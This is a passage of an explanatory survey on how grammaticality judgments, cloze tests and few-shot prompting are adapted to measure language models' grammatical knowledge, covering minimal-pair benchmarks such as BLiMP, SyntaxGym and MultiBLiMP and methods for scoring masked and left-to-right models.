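# Grammaticality judgments, cloze tests and few-shot prompting as tests of what language models know

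## Three tests made for people and how a language model takes them

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next (or missing) piece of text. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing but do not give it the rules of grammar or a list of facts, so any grammar or facts it has must come from learning to predict text. Since about 2016 researchers have been measuring how much of each models learn this way, and most of their tests come from the study of people. Linguists ask speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Psychologists and language teachers use the cloze test, in which readers supply a word that has been removed from a text. Experimenters in many fields show participants some examples before the real questions begin, and the nearest equivalent with a language model is few-shot prompting.

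None of these tests carries over to language models unchanged. A person answers by saying "yes", writing down a word or circling a number, but a language model returns probabilities, so the researcher has to decide which probabilities to use and what counts as a right answer. Two researchers can make different choices for the same model and sentence and reach opposite results.

### Acceptability judgments

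In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) treated a language as a set of sentences and its grammar as a device that produces all the grammatical sentences and no ungrammatical ones. A linguist tests a proposed grammar on clear cases, which are strings of words that speakers definitely accept or reject, and then uses the grammar to decide the doubtful ones.

What makes a string grammatical in the first place? It cannot be that the string means something, Chomsky argued, and gave this pair:

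- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognizes that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read the first aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence and remember it more easily, while they read the second like a list of unrelated words. Chomsky argued that "grammatical" therefore can't mean "meaningful". He argued that it can't mean "common" or "probable" either, because presumably no one had ever uttered either string, so a statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds. He made the same point with a blank to fill. A speaker may never have met either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but still knows at once that only "whale" can go there.

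Chomsky concluded that probabilistic models, which include language models, give no particular insight into the basic problems of syntax. His conclusion rests on the false assumption that such models must treat all unseen strings alike. Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, describe how the computer scientist Fernando Pereira replied in 2000 with a simple statistical model. It sorts words into classes, so it can estimate the probability of an unseen pair of words from similar pairs. The model made Chomsky's sentence roughly 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. But Niu and Penn also report that another simple model ranked ten reorderings of the same five words differently depending on which collection of texts it was built from. Linguists still dispute whether probability can stand for grammaticality at all.

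For a long time linguists called speakers' reactions to sentences "grammaticality judgments". In *Judgment Data*, Schütze and Sprouse (2011) consider the term misleading, because nobody can look into their own mental grammar. Speakers can only report how good or bad a sentence sounds. A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language. Its acceptability is how natural it seems to speakers, which depends on grammar but also on meaning, length and ease of processing. The two can differ. For example, "The man that the woman that the dog bit likes eats fish" breaks no rule of English, since each subject has its verb, but almost everyone finds it bad.

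Experimenters collect the judgments in several ways. In a forced choice, participants see two sentences and pick the better one. In a yes/no task, they see one sentence at a time and accept or reject it. In a rating task, they place each sentence on a scale, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter gives a reference sentence a value, such as 100, and participants rate other sentences in proportion to it, so a sentence twice as good would get 200. This method seemed to offer finer measurement, but Jon Sprouse later found that people cannot make such ratio comparisons between sentences.

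The choice of task affects what an experiment can detect. Sprouse and Diogo Almeida took 48 phenomena from a syntax textbook and worked out how many participants, each giving one judgment per condition, it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting each phenomenon, for 95% of the phenomena. Forced choice needed 11 people and magnitude estimation 35. But forced choice does not show how acceptable each sentence is, since both may sound fine or both terrible. The yes/no task has a weakness that will matter for language models. People may draw the line in different places, and a lenient participant can accept a bad sentence while still hearing that it is worse than a good one.

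Grammaticality judgments are fairly reliable, at least for textbook cases. Sprouse and Almeida took 469 data points based on linguists' informal judgments from a single textbook and tested them on 440 people without linguistic training. At most 2% failed to replicate. People also rate many sentences in the middle of the scale, but Schütze and Sprouse warn against inferring from such graded ratings that grammar itself comes in degrees. People also give graded ratings of how well a number fits the concept "even number", although every whole number is either even or odd.

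### The cloze procedure

Wilson L. Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The experimenter deletes words from a passage, at random or at regular intervals, and asks readers to restore them. The more words they restore, the more readable the passage. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the mind's tendency to complete an unfinished shape.

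Taylor took care to distinguish the procedure from the ordinary school test it resembles, in which the examiner picks the blanks to find out whether the pupil knows particular things. Andy Matuschak stresses in his notes on Taylor's “Cloze Procedure” that the original deletions were random, a condition that later users of the word often dropped. Taylor's interest soon moved from texts to readers. Taylor (1956) reported in *Recent Developments in the Use of “Cloze Procedure”* that the method also worked in Korean and with spoken material, that it picked up individual differences in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge, and that it could gauge the entropy of prose, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A cloze score can thus reflect the text, the reader's command of the language or the reader's knowledge of the subject, and a wrong word alone does not show which was responsible.

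Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use the procedure to measure how predictable a word is. They usually give a group of people a sentence without its last word, or only the start of a sentence, and ask them to continue it. If 80 out of 100 people complete "The archer released the" with "arrow", the cloze probability of "arrow" in that context is 0.80. When a word has a high cloze probability, readers tend to spend less time on it and to show a weaker electrical brain response to it.

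Cloze probability is the closest measure in human research to the probability that a language model produces, but it is coarser. Each of the 100 people gives one word, so the smallest share above zero is 0.01. If nobody writes "interview", its cloze probability is zero, the same as that of "of". A language model gives a probability to every word it could produce, so it can distinguish an odd continuation from an impossible one. Chomsky said frequency could not make this distinction.

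### Instructions and practice items

Schütze and Sprouse recommend telling participants in a judgment experiment to ignore the rules taught in school, whether the sentence is true or plausible, and how likely anyone is to say it. Experimenters often ask participants to imagine a friend saying the sentence and to judge whether the friend would sound like a native speaker. It is better not to ask whether a sentence is understandable, because "What did he wanted?" is understandable but ungrammatical. Hofmeister (2012) advises leaving out technical words such as "grammatical" and gives sample instructions for rating naturalness from 1 to 7.

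Some experiments also include two kinds of examples. Anchor items are sentences shown with their ratings, for instance one at the bottom of the scale and one at the top. Practice items are five to ten sentences at the start, shown without ratings, that cover the whole range from good to bad. Participants do not know that these are practice, and the experimenter leaves them out of the analysis.

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, into the text that the model receives before the test question. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The closest match in a human experiment is the anchor item, which also pairs a sentence with the desired answer. But the anchor item only gets participants to use the scale in the same way, and Schütze and Sprouse think explicit practice is generally unnecessary because people find the task natural.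 With a language model, the demonstrations may have to convey the whole task: that there is a question, that it is about form rather than truth, and that the answer should be one word. If performance improves after demonstrations, the improvement alone does not show whether the model already had the knowledge but did not know what the task was, or whether the demonstrations supplied some of the knowledge.

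### What a language model supplies

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and all three tests rely on these probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, or string probability:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

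Here w₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". The product is tiny for any sentence of normal length, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability. In base 2 it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Extra tokens and rare words also add surprisal, whether or not the sentence is grammatical, so a single sentence's total is weak evidence about its grammar. Researchers therefore usually compare two sentences that differ in one targeted feature, called a minimal pair, and they have built large benchmarks from such pairs.

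A model can also generate text. The software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer such as "yes" is generated in the same way as any other text, so a researcher can either read the answer or look at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer belongs.

The second option requires access to token probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their experiments because OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for its chat models. OpenAI later stopped users from obtaining the probability of an arbitrary token from another of its models. When a company returns only text, outsiders have only the model's written answers as evidence.

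Left-to-right models, such as the GPT series, predict each token from the text before it. Masked models, of which Google's BERT (2018) is the best known, learn to restore hidden tokens from the text on both sides. This training is a cloze test repeated an enormous number of times, and BERT's designers credited Taylor's procedure as their inspiration. Because masked models don't give next-token probabilities that can be multiplied together, researchers score a sentence by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the true words, each given all the others. They call the sum a pseudo-likelihood because it is not strictly the probability of the sentence. Hu and Levy used a version of it for Flan-T5, a family of Google models that learned to restore missing stretches of text before further training on instructions.

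Models also differ in their training after the first stage. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and answer questions. Of the three OpenAI models that Hu and Levy tested, one was essentially a plain text predictor, another had additional training on examples, and the third had that training plus reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. A base model given a question may well continue with a second question, since lists of questions are common in written text. Demonstrations help by giving it a pattern to continue. An instruction-tuned model usually answers straight away, but the extra training has also shifted its probabilities, so they are no longer purely an estimate of what people write.

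### One sentence, three tests

Hu and Levy use the words "The keys to the cabinet" to illustrate the difference between measuring a model and questioning it. The verb must be "are" to agree with "keys", but a person or model that went by the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would choose "is". The probabilities below are made up, and each word counts as one token.

The first test compares two full sentences, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is".

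| Word | Probability, "are" sentence | Surprisal (bits) | Probability, "is" sentence | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| keys | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| to | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| the | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| cabinet | 0.002 | 8.97 | 0.002 | 8.97 |
| are / is | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| on | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.08 | 3.64 |
| the | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
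| table | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Whole sentence | 4 in a trillion | 37.86 | 0.8 in a trillion | 40.18 |

The grammatical sentence is five times as probable, so the model passes. The first five words cancel out because they are the same in both sentences. Most of the difference comes from the verb, where "are" is four times as probable as "is". The rest comes from the next word, which is slightly less probable after "is".

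In the cloze test, the text stops after "cabinet". Suppose the model gives "were" a probability of 0.25, with "are" at 0.2 and "is" at 0.05 as before. The model passes again if the researcher only compares "are" with "is". It fails if the most probable word must match the one removed from the original text, "are", even though "were" is also grammatical. A masked model also uses the words after the gap, "on the table", and might give "are" 0.60, "were" 0.25 and "is" 0.10, which would pass under either rule.

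The third test asks a question after two demonstrations. The prompt contains "The dogs in the park is barking", marked as not a good sentence of English by the answer "no", and then "The teacher near the windows is smiling" with the answer "yes". After these comes one of the two test sentences, with the answer left open. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Test sentence | "Yes" | "No" |
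|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are on the table | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| The keys to the cabinet is on the table | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The model's more likely answer is "yes" both times, which is right for the good sentence and wrong for the bad one, so it scores 50%, the same as chance. But comparing the two rows shows that "yes" is clearly more probable for the good sentence, so the model does distinguish between them. It behaves like the lenient participant in a yes/no experiment. A researcher could get around the leniency with a forced choice, putting both sentences in one prompt, numbered 1 and 2, and asking which is better. The researcher should then repeat the test with the order reversed, in case the model favors one number regardless of the sentence.

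Nothing about the model changed between these tests, and it passed or failed depending on the question and the scoring rule.

### Competence and performance

Linguists describe this kind of gap with the terms competence and performance. Chomsky (1965) defined competence as a speaker-listener's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of the language in concrete situations. He described the proper subject of linguistic theory as an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips. In real speakers, competence is only one of the factors behind performance. People sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", though most of them would reject the sentence if they heard it played back. Linguists attribute the slip to performance rather than concluding that the speaker lacks the rule.

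Schütze (2019) argues in *The empirical base of linguistics*, first published in 1996, that grammaticality judgments are instances of "metalinguistic performance", or performance in a task about language. He reviews how they may vary with the order of the sentences, repetition, context and the participant's schooling. Judgments are therefore indirect evidence of competence, though they are sometimes better evidence than the alternatives. Schütze and Sprouse cite experiments in which people with agrammatic aphasia, a disorder that disrupts grammar in speech, showed knowledge of the language in their judgments that they did not show in other tasks.

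Hu and Levy suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for a language model, competence corresponds to the probabilities the model assigns to strings, and performance to how it answers questions. To answer a question about a sentence, the model must make a metalinguistic judgment, and its probabilities may contain the relevant information even if it can't report it. In their experiments, measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as questioning the model, or better.

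The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models, arguing that their behavior directly reflects their competence. A person can recover from an error with more time, Katzir argues, but more time and resources do not help a language model. The same model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, but that text includes the prompt. Hu and Levy point out that adding examples to the prompt, or letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers, can correct errors. A model that writes out its reasoning is using more time. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do under another.

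Hu and Levy's proposal also has a problem. Rare words, length and implausible content all lower a string's probability, and they are among the things that make acceptability differ from grammaticality in people. So even if string probability reflects competence, it also reflects these other factors.

A failed test does not by itself show that a language model or a person lacks the knowledge being tested. Linguists had noticed that certain sentences with three clauses nested one inside another sound better if the writer leaves out a verb phrase that the grammar requires. A formal rating experiment did not find the effect. Sprouse and Almeida later calculated that an experiment using magnitude estimation would need at least 78 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, so the earlier experiment may have missed a real effect.

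A pass also needs checking. A model that gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after any noun would pass on "The keys to the cabinet" without having learned anything about agreement. It would fail on "The key to the cabinets", where the correct verb is "is", and a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail on both. Passing both is stronger evidence that a model has learned agreement, but these exact phrases may have been in its training text, because linguists have been printing them for decades.

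## Matched sentence pairs as a test of grammar, from 2016

No fixed probability cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in a language model. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, as Marvin and Linzen (2018) point out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. The probabilities of these sentences can't add up to more than one, so some of them must fall below any cut-off. Since 2016 researchers have mostly compared minimal pairs instead, and checked only whether the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

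### Verbs and the nouns in between

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) started with the English rule that a present-tense verb agrees with its subject. They called a noun between the subject and verb an attractor if it had the opposite number from the subject, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are".

They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and kept 90% of them for testing, because sentences with several attractors are rare. Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. They trained separate copies of it, each on a single task. One learned to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, another learned to label whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a third, a language model,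 learned only to predict the next word. To test the language model, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb, such as "writes" and "write", after the same opening words.

The copy that predicted verb number was wrong in 0.83% of cases, the sentence labeler in 2.5% and the language model in 6.78%. Most of the sentences were easy, and even a network that saw only the nouns was wrong in just 4.2% of cases. The copies differed much more on sentences with attractors. With four attractors before the verb, the number predictor was still wrong in only 17.6% of cases, while the language model did worse than chance. A Google language model with almost 2,000 times as many parameters was wrong in 28.5% of cases with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to learn this kind of grammar.

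Less than two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs purely as language models, on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, and searched through many settings for the best ones. On the 2016 test sentences, their English model made far fewer errors than the earlier language models and did almost as well as the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained on verbs directly. The kind of network and the training task were the same as before, so the 2016 failure came from the particular models, not from word prediction itself.

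Gulordava and colleagues also worried that a model could succeed without grammar. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", where "bark" is the obvious verb because parks and neighborhoods don't bark. To remove such cues, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of each test sentence with random words of the same grammatical type, producing openings like "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy". A plural verb is still correct, but meaning no longer helps the model choose it. They compared the LSTM with a simple statistical model that uses only short sequences of words.

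| Language | LSTM, original sentences (%) | LSTM, nonsense (%) | Short-sequence model, nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones. They scored only two or three points higher than the LSTM, and their accuracy fell about as much as the LSTM's did on the nonsense sentences. The English figures are weaker evidence because they come from only 41 original sentences of two types.

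Nonsense sentences keep a network from using meaning to choose the verb, but it could still use other shortcuts. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) mentions the suggestion that the networks gave every verb the number of the first noun in the sentence. That rule gives the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" but the wrong one in "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where "smiles" agrees with the second noun, "officer".

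### From single verbs to whole sentences

Comparing two forms of one word only works if the words before it determine which form is right. Marvin and Linzen wanted to test cases where they don't, such as "No students have ever lived here", which is grammatical, and "Most students have ever lived here", which is not. "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that normally needs a negative word such as "no" earlier in the sentence. The two sentences differ at the first word, but the second doesn't become ungrammatical until "ever", so Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of the complete sentences.

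They also stopped looking for hard sentences in existing text and instead wrote templates, filling the slots with words from short lists. This produced about 350,000 pairs covering verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items. People recruited online saw both sentences of a pair and picked the more acceptable one.

The LSTM was right on 94% of simple pairs like "The author laughs", and people were right on 96%. When a phrase such as "near the parents" came between subject and verb, the LSTM fell to 57% and people to 85%. With a clause in between, as in "The author that the minister likes laughs", the LSTM averaged 50%, the same as guessing, but its errors followed a pattern. It usually gave the higher probability to the verb that matched "minister", so it was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% of the time on sentences like "The authors that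 the minister likes laugh".

Some of the pairs were flawed because their two sentences differed in word frequency as well as grammar. On the simple pairs with "no" and "most", a model based on short word sequences scored 6%, far below chance, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". Researchers have studied this confound closely since 2021.

### Why the untrained comparison won

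Other researchers kept the yes/no judgments that linguists use instead of comparing pairs. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018; journal version 2019) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, with the published judgment on each. Researchers train a network further on 8,551 of the labeled sentences, then have it classify sentences it has not seen. Five linguistics PhD students agreed with the published labels 86.1% of the time on average, and by the end of 2019 models such as BERT were approaching or exceeding that level.

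But a network that scores high on CoLA may have learned the grammar while learning to predict text, or it may have picked it up from thousands of labeled examples. Leaving out the training on labeled examples brings back the problem of choosing a cut-off. Niu and Penn cite a language model that classified 65.2% of CoLA's main test sentences correctly with the best cut-off its testers could fit. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so answering "acceptable" every time would have scored higher.

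The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020), avoided both problems by using only minimal pairs. It needs no labeled training data or cut-off, works on any model whose probabilities a researcher can read, and gives separate results for each grammatical phenomenon. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, included it, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) called it a standard benchmark. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), minimal pairs are still the most common way to test a model's syntax.

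Unlike CoLA, a benchmark of pairs can't test whether a model accepts and rejects the same individual sentences that speakers do. This is a loss because speakers can reject a sentence heard alone, and most theories of grammar predict exactly that kind of yes/no judgment.

### What BLiMP contains and how early models scored

Linguists wrote BLiMP's 67 templates, and a program generates 1,000 sentence pairs from each. A template fixes the order of the phrases, and the program fills them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items marked for features such as number and the kinds of object a verb can take. The program sometimes produces odd sentences, like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. A model's score is the share of the 67,000 pairs in which it gives the whole acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one, so guessing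 would give 50%.

To check the labels, the team showed five pairs from each template to 20 people. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time. The team dropped two other templates that failed this check. The table gives scores for an LSTM, the large version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and individual people.

| Type of contrast | Acceptable / unacceptable | LSTM (%) | GPT-2 (%) | People (%) |
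|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | …one important book and Stacey cleans a few / …one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
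| Irregular verb forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Question word and gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Binding (what a pronoun refers to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
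| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands (where a gap can't occur) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All pairs | | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 was about as good as people at agreement but well behind them on islands, quantifiers and argument structure. Warstadt and colleagues also retrained the LSTM and a second network, Transformer-XL, on different amounts of text. Extending the trend, they estimated that each would need more than 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands and negative polarity items. The forecast did not hold for other models. GPT-2 was already far ahead of both networks after training on an estimated 8 billion tokens, and other models soon passed GPT-2.

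Comparing whole sentences could distort the results. If "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", a model could give "The cats are numerous" the higher total probability even if it rated "is" above "are" straight after "The cats". To check for this, the team rescored suitable pairs using only the word that decides the grammar. The two methods gave similar results when averaged over many templates, but they differed for some types of contrast. Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement when scored on whole sentences.

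### One region, several conditions

Another group of researchers borrowed a method from reading experiments. People who read "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet" tend to slow down at "tripped", because they have taken "brought" as the main verb and now have to reinterpret it as "who was brought". Psycholinguists call this a garden path effect and measure it by reading time.

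In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) used surprisal in place of reading time. They measured the surprisal of "tripped" and subtracted its surprisal in the same sentence with "who was" restored. The difference was 3.6 bits for an LSTM trained on about 90 million tokens, but only 0.3 bits for one trained on about a million. A network trained on the same million tokens with their sentence structure marked reached 2.8 bits. So the effect needed either a lot of text or explicit information about sentence structure.

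Human readers have more trouble the longer the misleading stretch lasts, but in a similar experiment, two of the four networks showed a smaller effect after a longer stretch, as if they had lost track of the sentence.

Measuring the same words in different contexts has an advantage, which Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues explain in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input* with the sentences "The old man the walls" and "The old manned the walls". The words "the walls" can follow only if the word before them is a verb. Their surprisal therefore splits into roughly two parts:

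S(the walls | context) ≈ S(the walls | verb, context) + S(verb | context)

The first part of the surprisal depends on how common the words are and is nearly the same for both sentences. The second part depends on how strongly the context led the model to expect a verb, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Subtracting one sentence's surprisal from the other's removes most of the first part.

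Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, brought together 34 sets of tests of this kind, which became known by the name of the website that hosts them, SyntaxGym. Most sets have 20 to 30 items, usually in four versions. For example:

| | No second clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| Without "as" | The doctor studied the book. | The doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office. (bad) |
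| With "as" | As the doctor studied the book. (bad) | As the doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office. |

A model that has learned how "as" works should show higher surprisal at the period after "book" when the sentence began with "As", and higher surprisal at "the nurse walked into the office" when the sentence began without it. In most sets an item counts as correct only if all the predictions hold, which lowers the chance score to about 25%. Wilcox and colleagues report that GPT-2 met the prediction about the period in 95.7% of items and the one about the second clause in 100%. In Futrell and colleagues' earlier experiments, all four networks showed lower surprisal at the second clause after "as", but in two of them surprisal did not reliably rise when the sentence ended without that clause.

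SyntaxGym and BLiMP also led to different views of what makes a model good at grammar. Warstadt and colleagues thought it was mainly the amount of training text, since the LSTM and Transformer-XL scored almost the same with similar training data despite their very different designs. Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same news text, from 1 million to 42 million tokens, and found that the kind of network mattered more than the amount of text. However, their GPT-2 models used word pieces taken from the original, much larger GPT-2, and scored far worse when they had to use whole words. Newer results suggest that both matter. In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on Romanian. Ten times as much text from video captions added about 9 points, and one kind of model consistently scored higher than the other.

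SyntaxGym's small test sets make its scores less precise than BLiMP's. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticizes some of SyntaxGym's tests of question words because, in every version, a word after the measured region could still make the sentence grammatical. High surprisal in that region means the model gave the continuation a low probability, which doesn't show that the model treats it as ungrammatical.

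### Scoring a masked model

For BERT and other masked models, researchers use the pseudo-likelihood instead of the string probability. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, made one copy of the sentence for each token and hid a different token in each copy. If each word is one token, "These patients do respect themselves" needs five copies:

- ___ patients do respect themselves
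- These ___ do respect themselves
- These patients ___ respect themselves
- These patients do ___ themselves
- These patients do respect ___

The sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities of the five hidden words:

PLL(W) = log P(w₁ | all other words) + … + log P(wₙ | all other words)

The researcher also computes the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) of "These patients do respect himself" and checks whether it or the grammatical sentence scores higher. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) illustrates this with made-up average scores of −0.8 for the grammatical sentence and −6.0 for the ungrammatical one. The mismatch can lower the score in more than one place, since "patients" is also harder to guess when the sentence ends in "himself".

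Scored this way, BERT and its successor RoBERTa beat GPT-2 on BLiMP by up to 3.9 points overall, and by about 10 points on islands and negative polarity items. BERT was trained on less than half as much text as GPT-2.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the method gives too high a score to rare words that a model splits into several tokens, as often happens. If "unicyclist" became "unicycl" and "ist", hiding only the first piece would leave "ist" in view and make the gap too easy to fill. They fix this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The correction changes results even on BLiMP, so researchers can compare two masked models only if they score both the same way.

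### How much a correct choice proves

When a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, its predictions are sensitive to the difference between the two sentences. If it does so across thousands of pairs with varied words, including nonsense, the result is hard to explain unless the model has some knowledge of the rule. Warstadt and colleagues thought GPT-2 was unlikely to reach human scores on subject-verb agreement without a general concept of number, but they noted that stronger proof would need other evidence, such as tests with invented words.

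A rule that is too narrow can also give a good score. In BLiMP's pairs with "that" and "what", the early models mostly succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a required gap, and failed when it had a gap it should not have had. A model that had learned how question words and gaps go together would have passed both. Accuracy can also vary between individual words. In one of Marvin and Linzen's models, accuracy on simple reflexive pronouns was 100% for "himself" and "themselves" but 49% for "herself".

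Pair accuracy also gives a model the same point whether the good sentence is a million times as probable as the bad one or barely more probable. Niu and Penn compared two models that both had 100% accuracy on part of an experiment with reflexive pronouns. They then measured the correlation between probability and grammaticality across all the sentences together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. One model reached 0.73 and the other 0.25. They recommend reporting this correlation instead of accuracy, though it loses some of the control that matched sentences provide.

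A model that chooses the correct sentence in a pair may still answer incorrectly when a user asks which sentence is grammatical. Researchers have tested models' answers to such questions since 2023.

### Other languages, and scores in 2025 and 2026

BLiMP's designers chose English because it was their native language. By November 2026, minimal pairs existed for more than a hundred languages, and researchers were making them in several ways. *RuBLiMP* (2024) introduces errors into real Russian sentences, after filtering out those that models may have seen in training. A Japanese benchmark collects examples from linguistics journals, and BLiMP-NL covers Dutch. BLiMP-RO combines 493 Romanian pairs written by linguists with 5,942 generated partly by computer and checked by people.

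*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has the widest coverage, with more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages. It takes sentences from existing collections annotated for grammatical structure and replaces a word in each with a wrong form from a database of word forms. The same procedure works for every language, but it can only test agreement. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) summarizes its results for 42 models. Accuracy was higher for languages with more text on the web, and training after pretraining may have lowered accuracy.

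Agreement is now close to solved in languages with plenty of text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites the Goldfish models, which have only 125 million parameters each, as averaging 95.8% on MultiBLiMP's European languages. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement only as a control, because current models handle it well.

Models still do worse on some other parts of grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) compares their results on polarity items with their results on agreement. In Greek, six models averaged 98.6% on agreement and 87.5% on polarity items. In Icelandic, they averaged 86.4% and 66.7%, though the polarity test had only 47 pairs. Larger models did not always score higher. On the Icelandic polarity items, a small Goldfish model scored 91.5%, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 85.1%. All of these models are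 open, so anyone can read their probabilities. The strongest commercial models are mostly missing from such comparisons, so their scores on the same pairs are unknown.

As models improve, more of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmarks. A template can produce a pair in which native speakers don't hear the intended difference, and having people check thousands of pairs is expensive. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined the use of a language model to do the checking on 348 English pairs from BLiMP and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, for which every individual human judgment is public, and found that it made the test easier. A model that checks the labels is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the models being tested, and it can throw out good pairs because it gets them wrong.

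## Fill-in-the-blank tests of language understanding, from 2016

In a cloze test, a model can fill the blank with any word in its vocabulary, whereas a minimal pair limits it to two sentences written by the researcher. Researchers can therefore use cloze tests to check whether a model can follow a story, identify who did what to whom, or take account of the word "not". The test seems well suited to language models because they are trained to predict missing or upcoming words. They need no instructions or further training to take it, and any page of text can supply test items.

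But human and model cloze probabilities come from different sources, as Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) explain in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*. The human probability is the share of people who give a word, while training fits a model's probabilities to the words in a large collection of text. The two would agree only if people in a cloze experiment chose each word as often as writers use it in the same context.

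Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, showed that the words people choose to continue a sentence don't match how often those words follow in written text. They took 300 four-word sentence openings from a trillion words of web text and asked 134 students to continue them.

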